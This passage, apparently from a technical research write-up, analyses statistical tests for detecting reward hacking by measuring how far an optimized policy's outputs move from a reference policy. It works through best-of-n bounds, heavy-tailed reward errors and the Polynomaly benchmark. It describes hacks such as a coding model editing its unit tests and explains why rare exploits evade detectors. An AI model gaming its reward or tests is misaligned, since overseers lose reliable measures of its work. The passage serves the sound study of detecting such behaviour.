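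We can see how selection changes the outcomes by looking at each outcome's quantile u, the share of the reference policy's outcomes for the same prompt that have a lower reward. If the reward is continuous, the quantiles of ordinary outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The kept outcome has a quantile below t only if all n draws do, which has probability t^n. Differentiating this probability shows that the kept outcome's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). Ordinary outcomes have a density of 1, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio of kept to ordinary outcomes.

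The best classifier labels an outcome "optimized" when this ratio is above 1, which happens when u is above n^(−1/(n−1)). For n = 4 the cutoff is 0.63. About 84% of kept outcomes are above it, and 63% of ordinary outcomes are below it, so the classifier is right 73.6% of the time overall. For any n,

TV = (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1))

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formulas for TV and KL, and one for chi-squared divergence, (n−1)²/(2n−1). The last column below uses the approximate power formula for classifier tests at a 5% false alarm rate.

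| n | TV | Best classifier accuracy | KL divergence | Held-out outcomes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.19 | about 97 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 73.6% | 0.64 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 89.0% | 1.84 | about 8 |

At n = 64, the number used for WebGPT, the best accuracy is 96.1%.

This calculation does not depend on what the reward measures. Suppose a planner simulates four ways for the cars to merge and picks one. Picking the one with the shortest average commute maximizes the true reward, while picking the one with the highest average speed may leave a car stuck on the ramp. The best classifier has an accuracy of 73.6% in both cases.

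The formulas assume a continuous reward. Researchers had often treated the KL formula as exact for language models, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. If every outcome has a different reward, the true value is below the formula by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely outcome. This gap is negligible for long responses, which rarely repeat, but it can matter for short ones. In the paper's example, two outcomes are equally likely and one has a higher reward. However large n is, KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, and the best classifier cannot exceed 75% accuracy.

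Pass-or-fail rewards, such as unit tests, behave similarly. If a model already passes 95% of the time, selecting at random among its passing answers gives a total variation distance of at most 0.05. The best classifier is then at most 52.5% accurate, so optimization against such a reward may be hard to detect.

The table also assumes a perfect classifier. Suppose the reward were a scrambled number computed from the text, with no learnable pattern. Best-of-16 outcomes would still be 89% distinguishable in principle, but a trained classifier would do no better than chance. A reward for something simple, like length, should be much easier to detect. But a harmless change in formatting is just as easy to learn as the superficial features that many hacks exploit, so this doesn't help the test single out hacks.

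### No improvement without a shift

Other kinds of optimization do not have such exact formulas, but they cannot improve a policy without changing its outcomes. If a reward depends only on the outcome and runs from 0 to 1, then by the definition of TV, its average cannot rise by more than the TV between the two policies. This applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

Suppose a support chatbot solves 60% of users' problems and training raises this to 80%. The total variation distance is then at least 0.2, so the best classifier is at least 60% accurate. A test using such a classifier would have 80% power with about 150 held-out outcomes. Any policy that is better than the reference policy must produce different outcomes.

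Many reward models have no upper or lower limit. For these, Mroueh proves a bound that uses KL, provided that extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference policy as they would be in a normal distribution:

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 · KL),

where σ is roughly the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. Raising the average by one standard deviation therefore takes a KL of at least 0.5. The bound works in one direction only, because a large shift can also bring no gain, or a loss.

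Training can shift a model's outputs very far while still improving them. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, KL typically reached around 10 before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n selection would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL, and the best possible classifier would then be right more than 99.9% of the time. This figure does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because KL does not determine accuracy. Still, a test with a decent classifier would probably have rejected long before the training did any harm.

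### What an ideal classifier recovers

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The policy maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x and a response y with proxy reward r(x, y), the best possible policy is

optimum(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

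Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. This distribution is the optimum because the objective for that prompt can be rewritten as β·ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are equal.

Dividing by the reference policy and taking logarithms gives

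log density ratio = r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses this identity to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. In a two-sample test, an ideal classifier's raw output is the log density ratio, so by the same identity it recovers the proxy reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives short answers to a question 50% of the time, medium answers 30% and long answers 20%, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives short answers 18% of the time, medium answers 29% and long answers 53%. The log density ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the three rewards minus 1.03. These ratios are the same whether training helped because the long answers explain more or did harm because they are mostly padding.

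The strength of the penalty also affects the test. With β = 1, the best classifier in this example has an accuracy of 66%. Halving β raises that to 80%, although the reward hasn't changed. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. If that response was rare before training, almost any classifier could tell the two policies apart.

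Because the unknown constant depends on Z(x), which differs between prompts, a tester can use the log ratios to compare rewards only between answers to the same prompt. An answer with a log ratio of 2 on one prompt did not necessarily have a higher reward than an answer with a log ratio of 1 on another. The scale of the rewards is also unknown unless the tester knows β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

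Real training stops short of the optimum, so the ratios may not match the reward the designers wrote. They always match some reward, however, because any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for a reward equal to β times its own log density ratio. This implicit reward includes whatever the training encouraged, and *IR³* (2026) uses a reward reconstructed from the trained model to look for hacking.

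Best-of-n selection reveals a little less about the reward, because its log density ratio, ln n + (n−1)·ln u, gives the ranking of the outcomes but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single-token outputs, best-of-n matches the KL-penalized optimum exactly only when the reward's shortfall from its maximum is exponentially distributed. As outputs get longer, under simplifying assumptions, the per-token KL divergence between the two shrinks toward zero.

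With either method, someone still has to judge whether the recovered reward is good. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize the common practice of monitoring training with KL, which they call "fundamentally oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift".

### Large shifts that designers want

Designers who train a model to reason often want a large shift in its outputs. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that trains a language model to solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning. The reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known correct answer and −1 otherwise. The paper drops the KL penalty because such a model "can diverge significantly from the initial model". A two-sample test would presumably reject here, and much of the difference would be the reasoning the training was meant to produce.

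*CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that useful new reasoning strategies tend to come from outcomes that the reference policy rarely produces. The usual penalty grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero, so it discourages those strategies most. In the paper's experiments, training gave larger gains on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without the penalty than with it. But the penalty helped preserve the model's factual accuracy and its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right). Training without the penalty therefore caused both good and bad changes, which a single distance cannot separate.

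A fixed reference policy also becomes less useful as training continues. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) finds that the KL penalty can come to dominate the training objective, so the policy's updates get smaller and smaller. It resets the reference policy during training so that the model can keep improving. A tester could reset the reference too, to keep the test from triggering constantly, but could then miss a hack that began before the last reset.

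Outlier scores have the same difficulty with useful new behavior, and a high score is also imperfect evidence that an outcome is unusual at all. Feature-based detectors measure distance in a network's feature space, and uncertainty-based detectors measure uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is the same as being out of distribution. Larger models and more data do not fix this.

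### Differences that the reward did not cause

So far, we have discussed differences between the samples that come from optimizing a reward. Spurious shifts have other causes and can be just as large, but most have a simple control.

A test that compares a model's outputs with human demonstrations can trigger simply because models and people write differently. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained linear classifiers on 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length. Across eight language models and five kinds of writing, the classifiers usually distinguished human from model text with over 90% accuracy, except for GPT-OSS 120B, at 79%. A test against human text therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from other differences between model and human writing. As a control, the optimized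 model's outputs can be compared with samples from the SFT model instead.

The comparison model should be the same SFT model from which the optimization started, because a classifier can often tell which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from different companies and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier could also distinguish different sizes of one model family with up to 85.5% accuracy, and a raw pretrained model from its instruction-following version with 96.8%. Paraphrasing the answers doesn't remove the need for the right comparison model, because accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated them.

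Different prompts are another common cause. Suppose 20% of the prompts in one sample ask for code, and 40% in the other. A classifier that recognizes code can reach 60% accuracy even if both samples come from the same model. Giving both policies the same prompts removes this difference. The tester should also keep both answers to a prompt together, in either the training data or the held-out data. Otherwise the classifier may associate a prompt's subject with the label it saw in training and mislabel the held-out answer, which can push its accuracy below 50%.

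Prompts cannot be matched in logs from real use, but *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) proposes a test that allows for differences in context. In its wildlife camera example, a batch of night-time images may contain only wolves and owls without anything being wrong, but an owl in a daytime batch is a real change. The test compares outcomes with similar contexts and averages the differences over the contexts in the new data.

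The permutation test also has to change, because shuffling the labels freely would destroy the link between context and sample. Cobb and Van Looveren instead estimate the probability that an outcome with a given context belongs to the new data, and draw new labels using those probabilities. For a chatbot, the context could be the topic of the prompt. The method cannot help with topics that never appear in the reference data.

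Sampling settings have a smaller effect. For one Llama model, Sun and colleagues could distinguish any two common methods of choosing the next word with at most 59.6% accuracy. Their classifier could tell apart five temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is, with 37.9% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Shan and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the accuracy of separating human from model text only from 82.2% to 79.5%. But even a small effect can trigger a test. With 200 held-out outcomes, a classifier with a true accuracy of 59.6% has about an 86% chance of doing so. Using the same settings for both samples controls for this effect.

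Differences in length and formatting are harder to classify. A difference is spurious if, say, one sample has a lower limit on response length, but training on human preferences also tends to change both length and formatting. In the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert explains that average users prefer longer, complete answers and that models learn to match the average rater. Lambert also compares three models' answers to the same 16 prompts before and after preference training. The earlier versions tend to write solid blocks of prose, while the later ones keep the same facts but put a definition first and add headers and numbered lists. Lambert considers the later answers easier to use, so this change looks like benign novelty.

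A tester can control for length by comparing answers of similar length, and for formatting by removing it from both samples. Neither step is likely to make two different models indistinguishable. When Sun and colleagues asked four models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the accuracy of identifying the model fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Matching on length can also hide a hack that consists of padding, so it is safer to run the test both with and without matching. If the difference disappears with matching, the next step is to check whether the longer answers are better.

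Some differences are hard to anticipate. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) describes simulated robot arms that learn from human demonstrations, using a classifier that distinguishes the robot's behavior from the demonstrator's. The classifier often relied on irrelevant details, such as the positions of nearby objects. This gets worse as the robot improves, because fewer differences in behavior remain for the classifier to use. A two-sample test could likewise flag a policy that behaves exactly like the demonstrations because of irrelevant details.

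Their solution is to collect observations that differ only in irrelevant ways and to penalize the classifier for separating them. The first few frames of each episode work well because the robot has not yet done anything. With this change, the robots reached the demonstrators' level on four tasks where the standard method failed. A tester could also use early frames to check the samples. If a classifier can tell which sample a driving run belongs to before the ramp car has moved, the samples probably differ in traffic conditions or in how they were recorded, and the test needs better controls.

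### A better null hypothesis

Even with perfect controls, the standard null hypothesis is that training did not change the outcomes at all. Nobody expects this of a policy that has improved, so rejecting it is not very informative. A more useful null hypothesis is that training changed the outcomes no more than benign training usually does. A tester can check this as follows:

1. Collect policies that were optimized in a similar way, measure their true reward, and keep those that do at least as well as the reference policy.
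2. Compare each of them with the reference policy, using the same test, and record a statistic such as the classifier's accuracy.
3. Compute the same statistic for the new policy.
4. Count the benign policies that have a statistic at least as large. With k such policies out of m, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

Suppose 19 benign policies have accuracies between 71% and 88%. The standard test may well reject all of them. Ranked against these 19, a new policy with 90% accuracy has a p-value of 1/20, so it just triggers the alarm at the 5% level, while one with 80% accuracy does not.

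Calibrating the test on benign policies requires at least 19 of them for a 5% threshold and 99 for a 1% threshold, and ten thousand outcomes from one policy still count as one policy. Someone also has to measure each policy's true reward, which the test was meant to avoid, although the same policies can be reused in many later tests. A fixed tolerance, which ignores differences below a chosen size, takes less work but doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate.

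The benign policies must also be comparable with the new one, with the same reference policy, prompts, sampling settings, classifier and sample sizes, and about the same amount of optimization. A threshold of around 74% accuracy, set on best-of-4 policies, would flag a benign best-of-16 policy, which can reach 89%. Matching by KL is not always enough, since OpenAI finds that best-of-n selection gets more reward than reinforcement learning at the same small KL. The set should also include different kinds of benign change. If all 19 policies learned to write more clearly, a policy that learned a new way of solving equations could be flagged by mistake.

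Calibration controls false alarms but does not ensure that the test detects reward hacking. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that making a detector less sensitive to unimportant changes also makes it less sensitive to harmful ones. Raising the test's threshold has this effect. The test has useful power only if hacked policies move further from the reference policy than benign ones do after the same amount of optimization. In best-of-n selection with a continuous reward and an ideal classifier, both move the same distance, so a test calibrated to flag 5% of benign policies also flags 5% of hacked ones.

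## Why some hacks escape the test: rare exploits, small samples and heavy-tailed errors

Best-of-n selection shifts the whole distribution of outcomes, so even a small sample reveals it. But a hack can affect only a few outcomes. For example, the ramp might jam in only one run in a hundred. Even if training shortened the average commute in the other runs by three seconds, a jam that adds five minutes would cancel the gain.

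### How many outcomes the test needs

Suppose a share e of the optimized outcomes are hacks unlike any demonstration, and the rest are unchanged. The total variation distance is then e, so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + e/2.

In the power formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive, the accuracy advantage is therefore e/2. With 5% false alarms and the usual binomial null, a power of 80% requires

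(e/2) · √n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)/2, so n ≈ 6.2/e².

The last column below gives the number of optimized outcomes that have a 95% chance of including at least one hack.

| Share of hacks | Best accuracy | Held-out outcomes for 80% power | Optimized outcomes for a 95% chance of one hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | about 620 | 29 |
| 5% | 52.5% | about 2,500 | 59 |
| 1% | 50.5% | about 62,000 | 299 |
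| 0.1% | 50.05% | about 6.2 million | 2,995 |

Half of the held-out outcomes must be demonstrations, so detecting a 1% hack rate takes 31,000 demonstrations. With only 200 held-out outcomes, hacks must make up about 18% of the optimized sample for the test to have 80% power. These figures are optimistic because they assume the classifier recognizes every hack. At a 1% hack rate, a classifier trained on 1,000 optimized outcomes has only about ten hacks to learn from.

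Much of the required sample size is due to the outcomes that have not changed. Under the binomial null, the prediction for each of them is a coin flip. Among 62,000 predictions, the number of correct ones has a standard deviation of about 124, and the hacks add only 310 correct predictions.

A tester can avoid most of this noise by counting only the outcomes that the classifier is nearly certain are optimized. If the distributions were the same, each of these would be equally likely to come from either sample. The probability that five out of five came from the optimized sample would then be 1/32, or about 3%, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same. At a hack rate of 1%, about 670 optimized outcomes have an 80% chance of containing at least five hacks. With an equal number of demonstrations, the tester needs about 1,340 held-out outcomes instead of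 62,000, provided that the classifier is nearly certain about the hacks and about nothing else.

### Searching for individual hacks

An outlier score that recognizes the hacks needs only one in the sample to detect hacking. At a hack rate of 1%, 300 optimized outcomes have a 95% chance of containing at least one hack. If a score that recognizes every hack finds none among 300 outcomes, the tester can be 95% confident that the hack rate is below about 1%.

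Real outlier scores also flag ordinary outcomes. With a 5% threshold, a sample of 300 outcomes produces about 15 flags on ordinary outcomes and three on hacks. The number of ordinary flags has a standard deviation of 3.8, so three extra flags would not stand out. Detecting the excess with 80% power by counting flags would take about 3,400 outcomes.

A stricter threshold helps if the hacks are extreme enough to pass it. With a 1% threshold, about 800 outcomes are enough. With a 0.1% threshold, the tester can go back to 300 outcomes and raise the alarm if the score flags two or more, which gives a false alarm rate of 3.7% and a power of 84%. Setting the 0.1% threshold by ranking requires at least 999 held-out demonstrations.

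It may be easier to have a person read the outcomes the score flags. At the 5% threshold, it flags about 18, and one in six of those is a hack.

A hack may also be rare because only some tasks allow it. Suppose a coding model's prompts fall into 50 equally common kinds, and in one kind the model can edit the unit tests that determine its reward. If it does so on half of those prompts, the overall hack rate is 1%. The tester could test each kind separately with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 50 tests to at most 5%. Each test needs about 60 held-out outcomes for 80% power, or about 3,000 in total. This works only if the tester's categories separate the tasks that allow the hack from those that do not.

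### What the chi-squared bound guarantees

The best theoretical case for using distance to detect reward hacking comes from a theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues prove. Let L be the gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, and T the gain in average true reward. Both are in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If the two rewards have a correlation of r > 0 under the reference policy, then

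T ≥ (1/r) · ( L − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. The theorem requires that the reference policy at least occasionally takes every action the optimized policy takes, in the same states.

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², and its average changes by L − rT between the two policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity differs between the two policies by at most its standard deviation times √χ². L − rT is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), which rearranges to the theorem.

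In a hack, T is negative. If the proxy reward has gone up, this is possible only if

χ² > L²/(1 − r²).

For example, if the proxy has gained two standard deviations and the correlation is 0.9, the policy can be a hack only if its chi-squared divergence exceeds 4/0.19, or about 21. The same inequality, applied to the proxy alone, shows that any gain of L, harmful or not, requires a divergence of at least L², which is 4 here. So if the divergence is between 4 and 21, the policy cannot be a hack.

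The theorem can rule out a hack even when a two-sample test would reject. Suppose the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. Best-of-16 selection then gains 1.77 standard deviations on the proxy, so a hack would need a divergence above 16. The divergence is 7.3, so the theorem rules out a hack, even though a good classifier could easily detect the shift. With best-of-64, the divergence is 31 and the threshold is 29, so the theorem no longer rules out a hack.

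Exceeding the threshold does not show that a policy is a hack. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward function consistent with a given correlation. Under that function, the gain in true reward is

rL − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − L²).

This becomes negative at the same threshold. Because some reward function attains the worst case, nobody can derive a higher threshold from L, r and χ² alone. With L = 2, r = 0.9 and a divergence of 30, the true reward could have fallen by 0.4 standard deviations or risen by 4.0.

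The theorem is also much less useful when the correlation is weak. At r = 0.5, a hack with L = 2 needs a divergence above 5.3, only about a third more than the 4 that any gain of that size requires. Estimating r requires measuring the true reward on a sample of reference outcomes.

### Far in chi-squared, close in total variation

Under the theorem, a hack must be far from the reference policy in chi-squared divergence. But a classifier's accuracy depends on total variation distance, which can be small even when chi-squared divergence is large.

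Suppose optimization moves 1% of outcomes into a region with probability one in a million under the reference policy. The density ratio there is 10,000. The chi-squared divergence is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 − 1, or about 100, but the total variation distance is about 0.01.

| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 73.6% |
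| Best-of-16 | 7.3 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 89.0% |
| 1% moved to a one-in-a-million region | 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 50.5% |

The rare exploit has by far the largest chi-squared divergence of any policy, but it is by far the closest on the other two measures. The accuracy test would need 62,000 held-out outcomes to detect it, even though its chi-squared divergence is well above the 21 in the earlier example.

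Estimating chi-squared divergence from samples does not solve the problem. A sample of 10,000 optimized outcomes would contain about 100 exploits, but 10,000 demonstrations would have only a 1% chance of containing one. If the demonstrations contain none, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the exploit's reference probability is below about 3 in 10,000, so the divergence could be as low as 0.3. Training can draw far more samples than a tester does, and a run that draws ten million responses from the starting policy would produce a one-in-a-million exploit about ten times.

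The exploits are easier to find if the tester can read both models' probabilities, because each exploit is 10,000 times as likely under the optimized model as under the reference model. This ratio averages 1 under the reference model, so at most one reference outcome in a thousand can have a ratio of 1,000 or more. The tester can therefore flag outcomes with high ratios and know the limit on false alarms among reference outcomes. But useful new behavior can also produce high ratios, especially in long responses, where small changes in the probability of each word multiply.

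A rare exploit also has to score extremely high to raise the average proxy reward by much. To raise it by two standard deviations, 1% of outcomes would have to score about 200 standard deviations above the mean. If scores are normally distributed under the reference policy, the top one-in-a-million outcomes average only 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and moving 1% of outcomes there raises the average by just 0.05 standard deviations. Rare exploits can raise the average substantially only if the score distribution has a much heavier tail.

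### Catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy because of errors. They prove that for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

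The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the share of outcomes that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. If the original probability of scoring above t was p, the KL divergence is about

(c/t) · ln( c/(t·p) ).

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. The result applies to language models because text generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

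For example, suppose the probability of scoring above x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1, which makes the average score 1.5. Two policies can both double it to 3:

| | Share of outcomes boosted | Reference probability of these outcomes | KL | TV | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.013 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Scores above 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.00003 | 0.000001 | 1 million |

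The accuracy test would need about six million held-out outcomes for the first policy and six trillion for the second. Chi-squared divergence moves in the opposite direction, as expected from the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, measures that weight large density ratios more heavily than KL does can limit the gain in proxy reward.

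If the true reward is light-tailed, it can improve only slightly when the KL divergence is small. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of all the benefit of optimization "catastrophic Goodhart", but the theorem does not imply that the true reward falls. The exploits would also have to do some harm to count as reward hacking in the sense used here.

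The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow. A high-reward hack would then spread to more outcomes, which makes it easier to detect. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed level. Making hacks more severe then raises the proxy reward with little added KL, and they expect the policy to sacrifice quality elsewhere to keep KL at that level.

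Light tails make rare hacks much harder to sustain. With normally distributed scores, raising the average by two standard deviations through hacks in only 1% of outcomes requires a KL divergence of about 200. In OpenAI's experiments, the true objective typically started to fall at a divergence of around 10. At that divergence, hacks would have to make up at least about 19% of outcomes to produce the same gain. (This follows from Mroueh's bound on the reward gain and from the fact that mixing hacks into unchanged outcomes reduces the divergence by at most 0.69.) If these hacks are unlike the demonstrations, the best classifier is at least 59% accurate and the test needs only about 180 held-out outcomes.

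### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

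They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found with Starling was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that the rewards look light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too, but they did not measure the errors directly. A sample of 16,000 texts would have less than a 2% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit, and their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

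Later work mostly agrees that rewards for ordinary text look light-tailed. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the rewards for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, which is light-tailed, and reports evidence that this is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

They got a different result when they attacked the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 by training a small language model to find token sequences that it scores highly, bypassing the usual conversion to text. Even with a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards was heavier than normal. Skywork-Reward-V2's scores kept rising, while those of a second reward model rose and then fell.

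This attack shows that a reward model can give extreme scores to outputs that ordinary sampling misses. But Zhang and colleagues measured the tail under the attacking policy, while the theorem requires a heavy tail under the reference policy. The attack also used an unusual input route, so ordinary training may never find these outputs.

Estimating the shape of a tail takes a lot of data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studies the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for faster-falling tails such as the normal distribution's, and negative for many distributions with an upper limit. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' tail indices takes about 1,570 extreme outcomes from each model. If the top 5% of outcomes count as extreme, that requires over 30,000 prompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs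 seemed to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

Zhou also found that scores with an upper limit can look heavy-tailed when they are not. Toxicity scores between 0 and 1 gave tail indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, but after a transformation that removed the limits, the indices were close to zero or slightly negative. The rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured had no such limit, so Zhou considers their conclusion unaffected. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt from rewards between 0 and 1. That index describes how closely the scores cluster near the maximum, so a high value is not evidence of unbounded errors.

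Catastrophic Goodhart is also possible when the tail index is zero. The lognormal distribution has an index of zero, but its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so the theorem applies to it.

### Light tails are not enough

Optimization can do harm even if reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But OpenAI found that optimizing reward models eventually lowered the true objective. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors and the true reward are not independent.

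They give an example in which smaller errors make things worse. The true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. An excellent outcome then gets only the score it deserves, while a mediocre one can get a much higher score by luck. As the required score rises, nearly all the selected outcomes are mediocre ones with large errors, so their average true reward levels off at 1. If every outcome had errors of this size, it would rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but among the mediocre outcomes, those with a true reward near 1 need the least luck and come to dominate.)

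Heavy-tailed errors can cause a decline even when they are independent of the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if the true goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outcomes. Their rule of thumb is that with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% can give worse results than milder selection, though not necessarily worse than the reference policy. This selection is easy to detect, because the best classifier can distinguish the top 49% from all outcomes with about 75% accuracy.

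*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes best-of-n selection among correct and incorrect answers by comparing the highest-scoring answer of each kind. Suppose half the answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. The score then has a correlation of about 0.3 with correctness, so it is a reasonable proxy by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues.

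Among 64 answers, the highest-scoring correct one scores about 3.1 on average and the highest-scoring incorrect one about 4.1, so selection usually picks an incorrect answer even though half of the reference policy's answers are correct. This hack occurs with light-tailed errors. An ideal classifier can easily detect it, as it can any best-of-64 selection on a continuous score.

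## Experiments in simulated control tasks with a known true reward

A simulator can calculate the true reward of any policy, so researchers can test a detector by having it score policies without access to that reward and then checking the scores against it. Pan and colleagues did this with Polynomaly, the first systematic test of whether distance from a trusted policy reveals reward hacking.

### How larger policies come to hack

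The experiments behind the benchmark test nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulators: traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Polynomaly uses the traffic and COVID simulators.

In the traffic simulator, human-like drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The two road layouts are the highway merge and a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one. In the bottleneck, the policy controls one to four cars among ten to twenty human-like ones. The true reward favors short commutes and gentle acceleration.

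The COVID simulator follows infections in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, loosens or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost, while the proxy leaves out political cost.

Pan and colleagues varied the strength of optimization by training neural networks of different sizes, the largest with hundreds to tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. Four of those five cases showed a phase transition, in which the policy's behavior changed qualitatively beyond a certain network size and the true reward fell sharply. The cars that stop on the ramp in the merging task are one example.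 In the COVID task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it was politically damaging because the public saw strict rules and few signs of infection.

Phase transitions make hacking hard to predict from trends, because the smaller networks show little sign of it beforehand. The paper therefore argues for checking each new policy with a detector.

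### The detection task

Polynomaly has five tasks. Each gives the detector one trusted policy and 10 to 23 other policies of different sizes, which it scores by how suspicious they are. One author labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing the policies' true rewards, averaged over 5 traffic runs or 32 COVID runs. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

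The trusted policy is a small or medium-sized network that earns a reasonable true reward. Using a network instead of a human demonstrator keeps the many harmless differences between people and trained policies out of the detector's comparison.

A policy is "problematic" if it does badly relative to the other policies, even if it is no worse than the trusted one, so the label differs slightly from "hacking" as defined here. In one of the merging tasks, the proxy seems to give too little weight to smooth acceleration. According to the paper, that proxy causes no misalignment, yet 7 of the task's 10 policies are labeled "problematic".

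### From action distances to a score

The detector works as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy. A run lasts 270 steps in traffic and 200 in COVID.
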